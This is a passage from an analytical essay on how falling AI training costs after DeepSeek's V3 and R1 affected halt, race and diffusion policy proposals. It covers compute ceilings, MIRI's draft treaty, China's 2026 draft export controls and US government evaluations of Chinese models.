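| China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2027, most of it in one project | Dean, April 2025 | Its share is far from 12 per cent, or stays divided among companies |
| China trails by three to six months through 2028 | AI Futures Project, 2025 | It overtakes the United States or falls a year behind |

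The prediction about Chinese chips was holding in September 2026, when Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia that year. Anthropic adopted the date for very powerful AI as company policy. In its March 2025 advice to the US government, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company said it expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

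Amodei's prediction about reasoning models matters most for the number of actors a plan has to cover, and its wording is ambiguous. Read literally, it means that few companies would still be able to make a good reasoning model. But a week or so later he told ChinaTalk that multiple players would soon produce models of DeepSeek's quality very cheaply, so he must have meant that few would keep up with the frontier as it moved. The fair test is how many companies stay within a few months of the best public model, and how many of those have anything like a million chips. He gave no date beyond "rapidly", but his forecast of a unipolar world in 2026 or 2027 depends on that number being small by then.

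## How halt advocates read DeepSeek, from January 2025

Falling training costs were a harder problem for halt advocates than for race advocates, who could treat them as a reason to buy more chips. Most halt advocates wanted to enforce a ban by limiting compute, but any fixed limit permits more capability each year as methods improve. Yudkowsky had already written in 2023 that the cap he proposed would have to fall over time. V3 and R1 gave halt advocates a public example of the problem, from a company that Western regulators had no power over.

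### How fast a ceiling loosens

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to train today, the law sets a ceiling of L, and efficiency rises by a factor of g each year. The number of years until the capability fits under the ceiling is

t = log(C / L) / log g

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today needs 100 times the compute that a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP allows. If efficiency rises fourfold a year, it will fit under the ceiling after log 100 / log 4 = 3.3 years, or after 2.6 years if efficiency rises sixfold a year. At the fourfold rate, lowering the ceiling to 10^23 FLOP delays the capability by only another 20 months.

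Enforcement gets harder over the same period because the run needs fewer chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s today. The table shows how many years pass before the same capability fits under the ceiling, and before a 100-day run needs so few chips that inspectors might miss it.

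| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fits under 10^24 FLOP | Needs under 1,000 H100s | Needs under 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (Scher and colleagues) | 4.2 years | 3.1 years | 5.2 years |
| 4× (Amodei) | 3.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.1 years |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 16× (MIRI's low estimate) | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |

These figures are based on methods improving at their old rate, though a halt would probably slow that improvement. On the other hand, a patient violator could run fewer chips for longer than 100 days.

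A ceiling on training compute might gain little time. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed to match a given model falls fourfold each year, another developer could match V3 with 10^24 FLOP around the end of 2025.

### The first responses

*The Game Board has been Flipped* (28 January 2025) concluded that an international agreement was now far more important than its author had thought, because the United States could no longer count on winning the race and imposing limits on everyone else. The author was unsure whether recent events had made such an agreement more or less likely. China might already have enough compute to build AGI, in which case export controls would not have time to work. And if DeepSeek achieved its stated goal of releasing AGI openly, many more countries would matter. Both possibilities make a treaty more necessary but harder to negotiate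 and enforce.

A day later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, argued in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* that V3 had not made compute thresholds pointless. He said that the scaling laws still held, that DeepSeek would have built a better model by using the same methods with more compute, and that richer laboratories would now adopt those methods.

This is the performance effect, and it is a good defence of thresholds that pick out the most capable models of the day, such as the reporting rule in President Biden's executive order. It is a weaker defence of a ceiling meant to prevent a dangerous capability altogether, because that ceiling's success depends on the smallest training run that could produce the capability, and the access effect keeps making that run smaller.

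Mowshowitz also noticed that anyone who released a base model was now in effect releasing a reasoning model too. This makes a halt harder, because it could not take back models that had already been released. He cited a test in which researchers needed only 17,000 worked examples, not the 800,000 that DeepSeek had used, to turn an ordinary model into one that beat a preview version of o1.

In *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn't be higher* (*The Spectator*, 2025), Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture and a prominent opponent of the race to superintelligence, called R1's method a "clever engineering trick" that other companies could quickly adapt. He expected such tricks, combined with more compute, to produce increasingly intelligent systems. He presented DeepSeek as the latest event in a dangerous race, which is a reason to want a halt but leaves open whether a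 halt based on chips could still work.

### A high ceiling with other rules behind it

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wanted a compute cap before DeepSeek released any of these models. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, called for worldwide limits on the compute used to train a neural network and on how fast anyone may run it. He published a much longer version, *Keep the Future Human*, in March 2025. It proposes starting limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a system, and would require developers to report anything trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

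Aguirre would have developers count the compute used to prepare the data and, for a distilled model, the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from. A company therefore could not escape the cap by distilling a banned model into a small one. But V3 would have been legal, since the limit is about 250 times the compute it used.

He writes in a footnote that R1 revealed no "special sauce" was necessary to make a model improve by thinking for longer, but that the episode did not affect the essay's core claims. That is fair for his main claim, that people could not control a superintelligence, but less convincing for the cap on compute. In another footnote he says the compute needed for a given result in image recognition had fallen 2.5-fold a year, and concedes that if this also held for the most capable AI, a compute limit would not stay useful for very long. The central estimates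 for language models are all higher than 2.5-fold a year.

The cap was also loose from the start, because Aguirre set it above the compute of any model that existed in March 2025. It would not have stopped most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which used less than a tenth of the compute it allowed.

Besides the compute cap, he wanted developers to be strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. He also wanted them to need a licence for riskier systems, with the strictest requirements for those that have all three properties. An international agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved. Liability and licensing do not weaken as training gets cheaper, but they require someone to judge what a model can do. One attraction of a compute limit is that it applies before the model exists, when nobody can test its abilities.

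### A low ceiling and limits on research

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. Its website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI published the similar but fuller draft by Scher and colleagues on 18 November.

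The United States and China would lead the coalition in this draft, and each could veto decisions by the coalition's technical staff. The draft's rules are far stricter than Aguirre's.

| | Aguirre, March 2025 | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training prohibited | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model |
| Training that authorities oversee | Developers report above 10^25 FLOP | Inspectors approve and monitor above 10^22 FLOP |
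| Clusters that need special checks | About 1,000 H100s | More than 16 H100s |
| Algorithmic research | Not among the four main provisions | Ban or monitor research that makes general AI much more capable or cheaper to train |
| V3 | Allowed | Prohibited |

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. MIRI estimated that a training run of that size would cost around a million dollars. It set the ceiling so low because it thought negotiators should leave a wide margin, given that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It also expected the agreement to take effect in one to two years, and methods to improve in the meantime.

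At a threefold yearly gain, a training run at the ceiling would by then achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. But MIRI later estimated catch-up progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Even at 16-fold, a run at the ceiling would match one of 1.6 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP today, which could include models near the frontier. MIRI admits that the agreement would be a gamble on 10^24 FLOP being too little for superintelligence.

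The limit on clusters follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, if they ran at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic. Anyone with more chips than that would have to keep them in a monitored facility. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably detect clusters just over this size.

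### What the agreement would have done to DeepSeek

The draft agreement would have prohibited V3, which took three to four times the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues use V3 as an example of a near-state-of-the-art model that exceeds their limit. Its use of 8-bit arithmetic would not have lowered its compute count, because the draft counts lower-precision operations in full.

R1 would have stayed within the agreement's limits if V3 had existed before the agreement began. Training R1 from V3 would then have counted as further training of an existing model, which had a limit of 10^23 FLOP. R1's 41,000 chip-hours come to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP if the chips ran as fast as in V3's pretraining, and they probably ran more slowly while generating answers. R1-Zero would have come to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP at the same speed, but much of its training time also went to generating answers, so it may well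 have stayed within the limit too.

The restrictions on methods could still have stopped R1, because runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques and large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. Inspectors would not check runs below that threshold. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model took about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so a developer could have trained it on 16 H100s in about five days without telling anyone.

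The agreement would also leave V3 and R1 in circulation. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using these models, and aim only to prevent large modifications. V3 takes up 671 gigabytes and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so V3 could run on hardware that nobody monitored.

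The plan's compute ceiling would therefore have caught DeepSeek's V3, but only its limits on methods and research would have had much chance of catching R1.

### Can governments police research?

The draft would restrict research that greatly reduces the compute needed for general-purpose AI or moves its abilities towards superintelligence. It would also restrict work on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. The coalition's technical staff would decide which restricted topics to allow under monitoring and which to prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish work on the prohibited topics. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

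Scher and colleagues argue that a halt cannot last without such rules. If efficiency tripled every year, one H100 could do the work of 16 after two and a half years, and governments would eventually have to worry about ordinary consumer computers. Progress can also come in jumps, with less warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. An approach other than deep learning might need so little hardware that limits on chips would hardly matter.

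The obvious objection is that ideas are much harder to count than chips. An inspector can check a data centre's deliveries and electricity use, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm at home. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. To monitor the relevant people, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Countries would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. This would be far more intrusive than monitoring a few hundred data centres.

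The authors agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their best reply is that the alternative also requires more surveillance. If methods keep improving, a government maintaining the halt has to monitor smaller and smaller computers, including those in people's homes. Watching several thousand specialists may be less intrusive. A halt advocate therefore cannot avoid choosing between these kinds of surveillance by regulating only chips, although the argument does not show that either is acceptable.

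They also answer the worry that these powers would help authoritarian governments. They think the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This reply depends on superintelligence being near. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away would be accepting the surveillance now to prevent a distant and uncertain danger.

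The precedents are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even when a private citizen discovers it. In 1975 biologists agreed among themselves not to perform certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Scher and colleagues also point to the American arms-export rules that restricted encryption until 1996. But the government failed to restrict the RSA algorithm. AI methods resemble encryption more than bombs, because people can write them down in a few pages and try them out on a small scale without rare materials.

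Still, a restriction could slow research even if some people evaded it. Most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law, and V3's technical report lists 199 authors, a group that would find it hard to work in secret. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects, but admit that a few people exploring a new approach on common hardware might escape detection. Such people already have access to DeepSeek's published methods, so a research ban could only hold back later improvements.

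### Did DeepSeek cause the change?

The 2025 proposals show little sign that DeepSeek influenced them. Scher and colleagues mention V3 and R1 to show where their proposed ceiling lies, and use V3's author list to help estimate the number of researchers. They justify their limits on research with an efficiency estimate published in March 2024, nine months before V3, and with the transformer, which dates from 2017. Aguirre proposed his cap in 2023 and said that DeepSeek left his argument intact.

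Halt plans had already begun to cover more than compute. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, an early draft treaty that Andrea Miotti helped write, had the cap as its main provision. By October 2024, Miotti's *A Narrow Path* also proposed banning AI that improves other AI. In the August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) combined a ban on large training runs with restrictions on research, and acknowledged that verifying compliance would be difficult. The later drafts go further than *A Narrow Path* by restricting algorithms that people invent, but their stated reason is the long trend in efficiency, of which DeepSeek was one example.

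DeepSeek bears more directly on who has to sign a halt agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but no one else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. A country with a two-year lead might try stopping first and negotiating afterwards, but six months leaves little time to negotiate, so their plan makes China a founding member with a veto. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still presented the race as a coordination problem, in which nobody gains from building machines that escape control but everyone sees benefits in more capable AI.

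### Act sooner, or give up?

Falling training costs led people who feared superintelligence to opposite conclusions. Scher and colleagues want governments to act while frontier training still takes thousands of specialised chips. They think their agreement would probably be sufficient if it began soon, but that delay could make it unworkable. Others concluded that if almost anyone will be able to train a superintelligence, trying to prevent it is a waste of effort, and people should instead work on AI safety and defences against threats such as engineered diseases. One reader of MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which one H100 could perform in about 27 hours. No government could enforce a ban at that level, so the reader wanted a plan that did not depend on a ban.

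The case for acting sooner depends on how much the research limits would slow progress. If they cut the yearly gain from fourfold to 1.5-fold, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need 11 years to fit under the ceiling instead of 3.3, and if they cut it to 1.2-fold, 25 years. With no slowdown, an early agreement would keep that capability out of reach for only about three years, while Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last for decades. They are right that delay is harmful, but acting early is of limited use unless the research limits, the least tested part of their plan, work.

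Delay also makes inspection harder, for a reason that has little to do with the number of chips. Once AI systems can do much of the research themselves, inspectors have to watch what existing models do as well as what developers train. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement would be harder to defend for the models of late 2026.

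Giving up on a halt also relies on a guess about how much compute the first superintelligence would take, which nobody knows. DeepSeek showed that a developer could cheaply match a capability that already existed. If superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, and better methods cut that requirement fourfold each year, it would take 6.6 years to fall below a ceiling of 10^24. At 1.5-fold a year, it would take nearly 23 years. If superintelligence would take only 10^25 FLOP today, the requirement would fall below the ceiling in 20 months at the fourfold rate. The pessimists may be right, but they would need evidence for the lower figure, which DeepSeek did not provide.

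Aguirre expected compute caps to become harder to maintain and perhaps less relevant, but still thought them worth pursuing because even a temporary limit would gain valuable time. His argument is persuasive if governments can see the limit weakening and respond. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors test models trained on 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, and that the ceilings be lowered accordingly.

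Such tests would not reveal a method known only to a secret project. If a secret project succeeded, the countries that had kept the agreement would lack the technology. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of such a project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

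## How advocates of wide diffusion read DeepSeek, from January 2025

Advocates of wide diffusion welcomed DeepSeek's low training costs, which were a problem for anyone whose plan depended on compute staying scarce. They drew three conclusions, any one of which can be accepted without the other two. Some saw a victory for open research over closed laboratories. Others thought society should prepare for capable AI to spread, because nobody could prevent it for long. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that developers with small budgets would eventually build models almost as good as the most expensive ones.

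### Open research against closed laboratories

Within days of R1's release, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on social media that people who saw China overtaking the United States had misread it, and that open models were overtaking proprietary ones. He argued that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and from software and models that Meta had given away, and that everyone else could now benefit from DeepSeek's work because it was published.

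LeCun was right about how DeepSeek had worked. It built the small versions of R1 on open models from Meta and Alibaba, and other developers could use its methods after reading its papers. But "overtaking" was too strong in January 2025. OpenAI had introduced o1 four months before R1, and R1 trailed o1 in science and in recalling facts. LeCun worked for Meta, the best-known publisher of open weights.

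A success for open research also does not necessarily benefit open laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic could use DeepSeek's published methods on far larger clusters, while DeepSeek could not read their unpublished methods.

### Preparing for spread

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in an April 2025 essay that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to the misuse of AI. The access effect eventually brings a capability within many developers' reach, so keeping it from them would take ever more intrusive controls. Toner proposed using the time before a capability spreads, which she called an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for its misuse. For example, if a frontier model could help a novice make a pathogen, governments could use the time before such models became common to screen DNA orders and detect outbreaks better.

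How long a buffer lasts depends on how the capability spreads. If everyone has to train their own model and efficiency rises fourfold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs 40 months to catch up. If another laboratory publishes the weights of an equally capable model after six months, the buffer ends then for anyone who can run it. LeCun's hopes therefore conflict with Toner's plan, because the faster good open models appear, the less time there is to adapt.

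The buffer is also useful only to people who know it has begun. When a company keeps its strongest model internal and says little about what it can do, months may pass before anyone outside starts preparing. Toner's plan therefore depends on frontier developers testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting them early, though it doesn't require them to stop those capabilities from spreading.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for a similar policy from a different starting point. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adapt to a new technology. Even if models improved suddenly, the way people use them would change more gradually.

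Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation is close to unworkable, since knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and a state can easily afford the training. They also think trying would be harmful, because if everyone relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one would affect many people at once. They would put defences where the harm occurs. A request to a model for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can check the message and the sending account for signs of fraud.

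Both essays treat DeepSeek as at most a vivid example of a trend, so showing that V3 was less remarkable than newspapers reported would do little to refute them. It would count against the essays if capabilities stayed expensive for many years after they first appeared, or if governments found a tolerable way to contain those capabilities.

### The case that small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, made the more ambitious claim that even a developer whose spending never grows will come close to the best models, because scale brings diminishing returns. They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every training run, with a frontier developer, whose spending per run starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold each year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms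 make each operation 2.8 times as productive.

They use the scaling law

L(C) = 1,070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where L is the loss and 1.7 is the floor. With $1,000 buying 10^20 FLOP at the start, the gap between the two developers after t years is

ΔL = 0.85 · (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

Here 3.92 is the factor by which the meek developer's effective compute grows each year (1.4 × 2.8), and 14 is the same factor for the frontier developer (3.92 × 3.57). Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap does too. The table shows the results and how far the meek developer lags in time.

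| Years since the start | Frontier training budget | Gap in loss | Lag of the meek developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

The gap in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then closes, but the time lag keeps growing by almost six months a year. After ten years, the meek developer has only matched what the frontier developer had about five years earlier. In this model, a frontier developer that needs time for a race or a halt therefore has an ever longer lead over anyone on a fixed budget. Developers with small budgets "inherit the earth" only in the sense that each further year of progress reduces the loss by less.

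The conclusion depends much more on the scaling law's exponent than on the frontier developer's spending. When Gundlach and colleagues assumed that spending stops growing after five years, the loss gap hardly changed. With an older scaling law, whose exponent is 0.057, the gap peaks after about ten years. A $1,000 run was at the frontier around 2017, so under that law the gap could still be growing in 2026.

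Their evidence from real models is mixed. On a test of general knowledge, the scores of cheap models, priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, converged strikingly with those of the best models. For training compute, they had to use parameter counts as a stand-in, and the gap seemed constant or growing. They call these data inconclusive.

The theory also covers only training in which a system learns to predict a fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning, because a model that learns by trial and error is no longer approaching the limit of what human text can teach. R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so the theory applies more clearly to V3.

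### Does the measure have a ceiling?

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues showed that whether the gap between the two developers eventually closes depends on the measure used. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), they call a measure "meek" if the gap vanishes and "mighty" if it does not. Any measure with a ceiling, such as a score out of 100, is meek because both developers end up near the ceiling.

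They prove that, apart from some irregular cases, a measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. Most such measures are therefore mighty. Ho and colleagues' capability scale, built from benchmark scores, rises with log C, so on that scale the frontier developer pulls further ahead every year.

The same ability can often be measured in both ways. Suppose two models carry out a long task in independent steps, and one makes an error in 1 per cent of steps and the other in 0.1 per cent. Their accuracy per step is nearly the same, at 99 and 99.9 per cent. But the number of steps a model can complete with a 50 per cent chance of success is about 0.69 divided by its error rate, so the first manages 69 steps and the second 690. An engineer who checks the work every few minutes would hardly notice the difference, but it would matter a lot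 to one who wants to leave the model alone for a day. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute.

Comparisons between R1 and o1 relied mostly on tests with a maximum score. On one mathematics test both scored above 96 per cent, so no model could have beaten either by more than a few points. Such a test can show that R1 was good enough for that kind of problem, but not how the two would compare on much longer or harder work.

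The distinction also clarifies what the camps disagree about. Chess engines keep getting stronger, but a cheap phone can already beat any human champion, so someone who only wants to beat people doesn't need a better engine. Some dangerous abilities may be similar. Once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a better model adds little to the harm. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls can only delay the spread of abilities like these, which supports Toner. Race advocates have in mind contests such as those between two armies or two trading firms, where a small advantage can decide who wins and the side with more compute may keep that advantage indefinitely.

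### What a falling price shows

Diffusion advocates have good evidence that existing capabilities get cheaper quickly. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, faster than the cost of any earlier transformative technology. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

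Earlier estimates also varied by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices for a given performance fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. In another, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but 3.2-fold on the AIME, the competition on which DeepSeek had tested R1. The 13-fold average therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to a particular dangerous skill.

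At the average rate, a job that costs $1,000 today will cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two years. Someone with $6 can then do what only a well-funded user can do today. People with small machines benefit too. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several tests.

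The person with $1,000 still has an advantage over the person with $6. The estimate tracks the price of reaching a fixed score, so it covers only abilities that some model already has. The richer user also gets the lower price, and can spend the $1,000 on a harder job or on doing the old one about 170 times. The largest budgets are growing too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that its spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. If prices fall 13-fold a year while a company's budget grows fourfold, the company can buy 52 times as much work of a fixed quality each year, compared with 13 times as much for a user with a constant budget.

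In addition, the 13-fold figure is for the cost of using a model, not training one. Most central estimates of how fast training gets cheaper are lower.

### Publishing weights does not spread training

A person who downloads a model can run it, study it, retrain it for a special purpose or distil it into a smaller one, but needs a large cluster to train a successor at the next level of capability. DeepSeek's papers gave other developers its methods, but not its training data or chips.

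Running the largest open models is also expensive. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill the memory of 35 H100s, which would cost around $1.1 million at 2025 prices. Most people would use such a model through a hosting company. Because the weights are open, they can choose among hosts, so no single company can cut them off or set the price, but they still depend on someone else's hardware.

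Training is more concentrated than use. Everyone who used Llama's weights relied on Zuckerberg's decision to publish them, and after January 2025 many people relied on Liang's. If either had stopped publishing, existing models would have stayed in circulation and become cheaper to run, but users would have had to wait for someone else to publish a better one.

Wide diffusion is therefore more secure when more laboratories could publish a model near the frontier. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. With three laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is 49 per cent, and with ten it is 89 per cent. The hopes of diffusion advocates are therefore safe only if the claim that few actors can build frontier AI is at least partly false. The calculation assumes that the laboratories decide independently, but if the likely publishers are all in one country,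 a single rule could change all their decisions at once.

### China's draft controls on exporting models

On 16 October 2026, China proposed a rule that could do this. The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It invited comments until 15 November. From the day of publication, companies had to register before transferring or licensing a listed technology abroad.

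A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) takes from the draft's annex:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on the main public evaluations at the time of export.

*中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Caixin (财新网), confirms the threshold of 2 trillion parameters. The draft exempts certain ways of sharing a model, but no company by name. The ministry explained these exemptions in an interview that 谢 and 黄 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

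| What the company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Has already published the weights | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a restricted model for the first time | Needs a licence, but gets it automatically |
| Offers a restricted model abroad through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, which can be automatic |
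| Installs a restricted model elsewhere abroad | Needs a licence |

The rule would apply to several well-known models. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, says that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption for published models would not cover it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but is in the global top ten. It would be exempt because DeepSeek has already released its weights.

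The interim rule also applied to DeepSeek. In late October, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration and then published models and licensed them abroad. Registration is different from an exemption or a licence. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, had no independent confirmation of the claim, but Token Runner found that MiniMax had told the Hong Kong stock exchange the same about its own models.

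In this form the draft would barely slow open releases. Commercially, it would mainly affect companies that let foreign clouds host their models for a share of the revenue. 虎嗅网's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), an analysis for investors, predicts it would hurt Kimi K3's sales through Amazon's cloud more than DeepSeek, which runs its own service and gives its weights away. But under the draft, the government could start refusing licences simply by ending automatic approval. Officials had already considered a stronger measure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) repeats a Reuters report from July that they had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

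R1 was far below both fixed thresholds, but it would probably have met the ranking test as soon as the results came in, because Chatbot Arena ranked it third overall four days after its release. Unlike a fixed threshold, a ranking adjusts automatically as training gets more efficient. That suits a government protecting a competitive advantage, but a ranking is a poor way to contain a dangerous ability, because a model drops off the list once ten better ones exist, however dangerous it is.

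### A few controllable providers

In July 2026, prompted by the prospect of open weights for Kimi K3, Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* that most notions of AI policy and AI safety "rest on control", meaning that a small number of companies run proprietary models and others can intervene on their platforms. These companies can block dangerous requests and check who their customers are, but neither measure works once someone has downloaded a model. Clark, whose company sells closed models, also expected widely available models to bring great benefits, including a boom in new businesses.

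His observation is about who can provide frontier models, while Hoogland's was about who can train them. Even if only five companies in the world could train a frontier model, thousands could provide one as soon as any of the five published its weights. A regulator could then still watch every large training run but could no longer control how people use the resulting models. A halt treaty that prevented the training run would avoid this problem, but rules on customers and content would not.

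Diffusion advocates reply that safety never had to depend on a few providers. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, by 玉渊谭天, the Chinese account that announced DeepSeek's registration, makes part of this argument. Training a top model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, and with open weights any university or government can do it. This is an advantage over trusting a company's own tests. But someone who finds a dangerous flaw in an open model can only warn people about it, because nobody can repair or recall the copies already in use.

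Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defence outside the model because it doesn't have this weakness, but it takes time. Clark reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, and warned that defenders had only a short window. A software company can fix a flaw in that time, but a hospital probably can't replace old equipment, and a parliament would struggle to pass a law on DNA screening. Toner's buffer is too short for these slower defences unless governments start work based on a forecast, before the capability appears.

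Even well-prepared defenders may not benefit overall. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their theory predicts which abilities will spread to small developers, but not whether attackers or defenders will gain more from them. If one uncontrolled system is enough for a catastrophe, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe of superintelligence, the least safe model anyone can run matters most, and every additional publisher adds to the danger. If many safe systems can contain a few bad ones, the average model's safety matters more, and wide diffusion could protect people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will escape human control in this way, so evidence about the price of compute could not settle their disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares.

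## How far Chinese models trailed the frontier, September 2025 to November 2026

Aschenbrenner's race, Scher and colleagues' treaty and Toner's adaptation buffer all depend on how far Chinese models trail the frontier. In early 2025 people mostly guessed at this lag. Since September 2025, government testers in the United States and Britain have run the main Chinese models themselves and estimated the lag at four to ten months. Other measures have given less than two months.

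### Early American tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports that the best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model tested, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

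Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only modestly better than V3.1. The scores, in per cent, show how much the gap depended on the kind of test.

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
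| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
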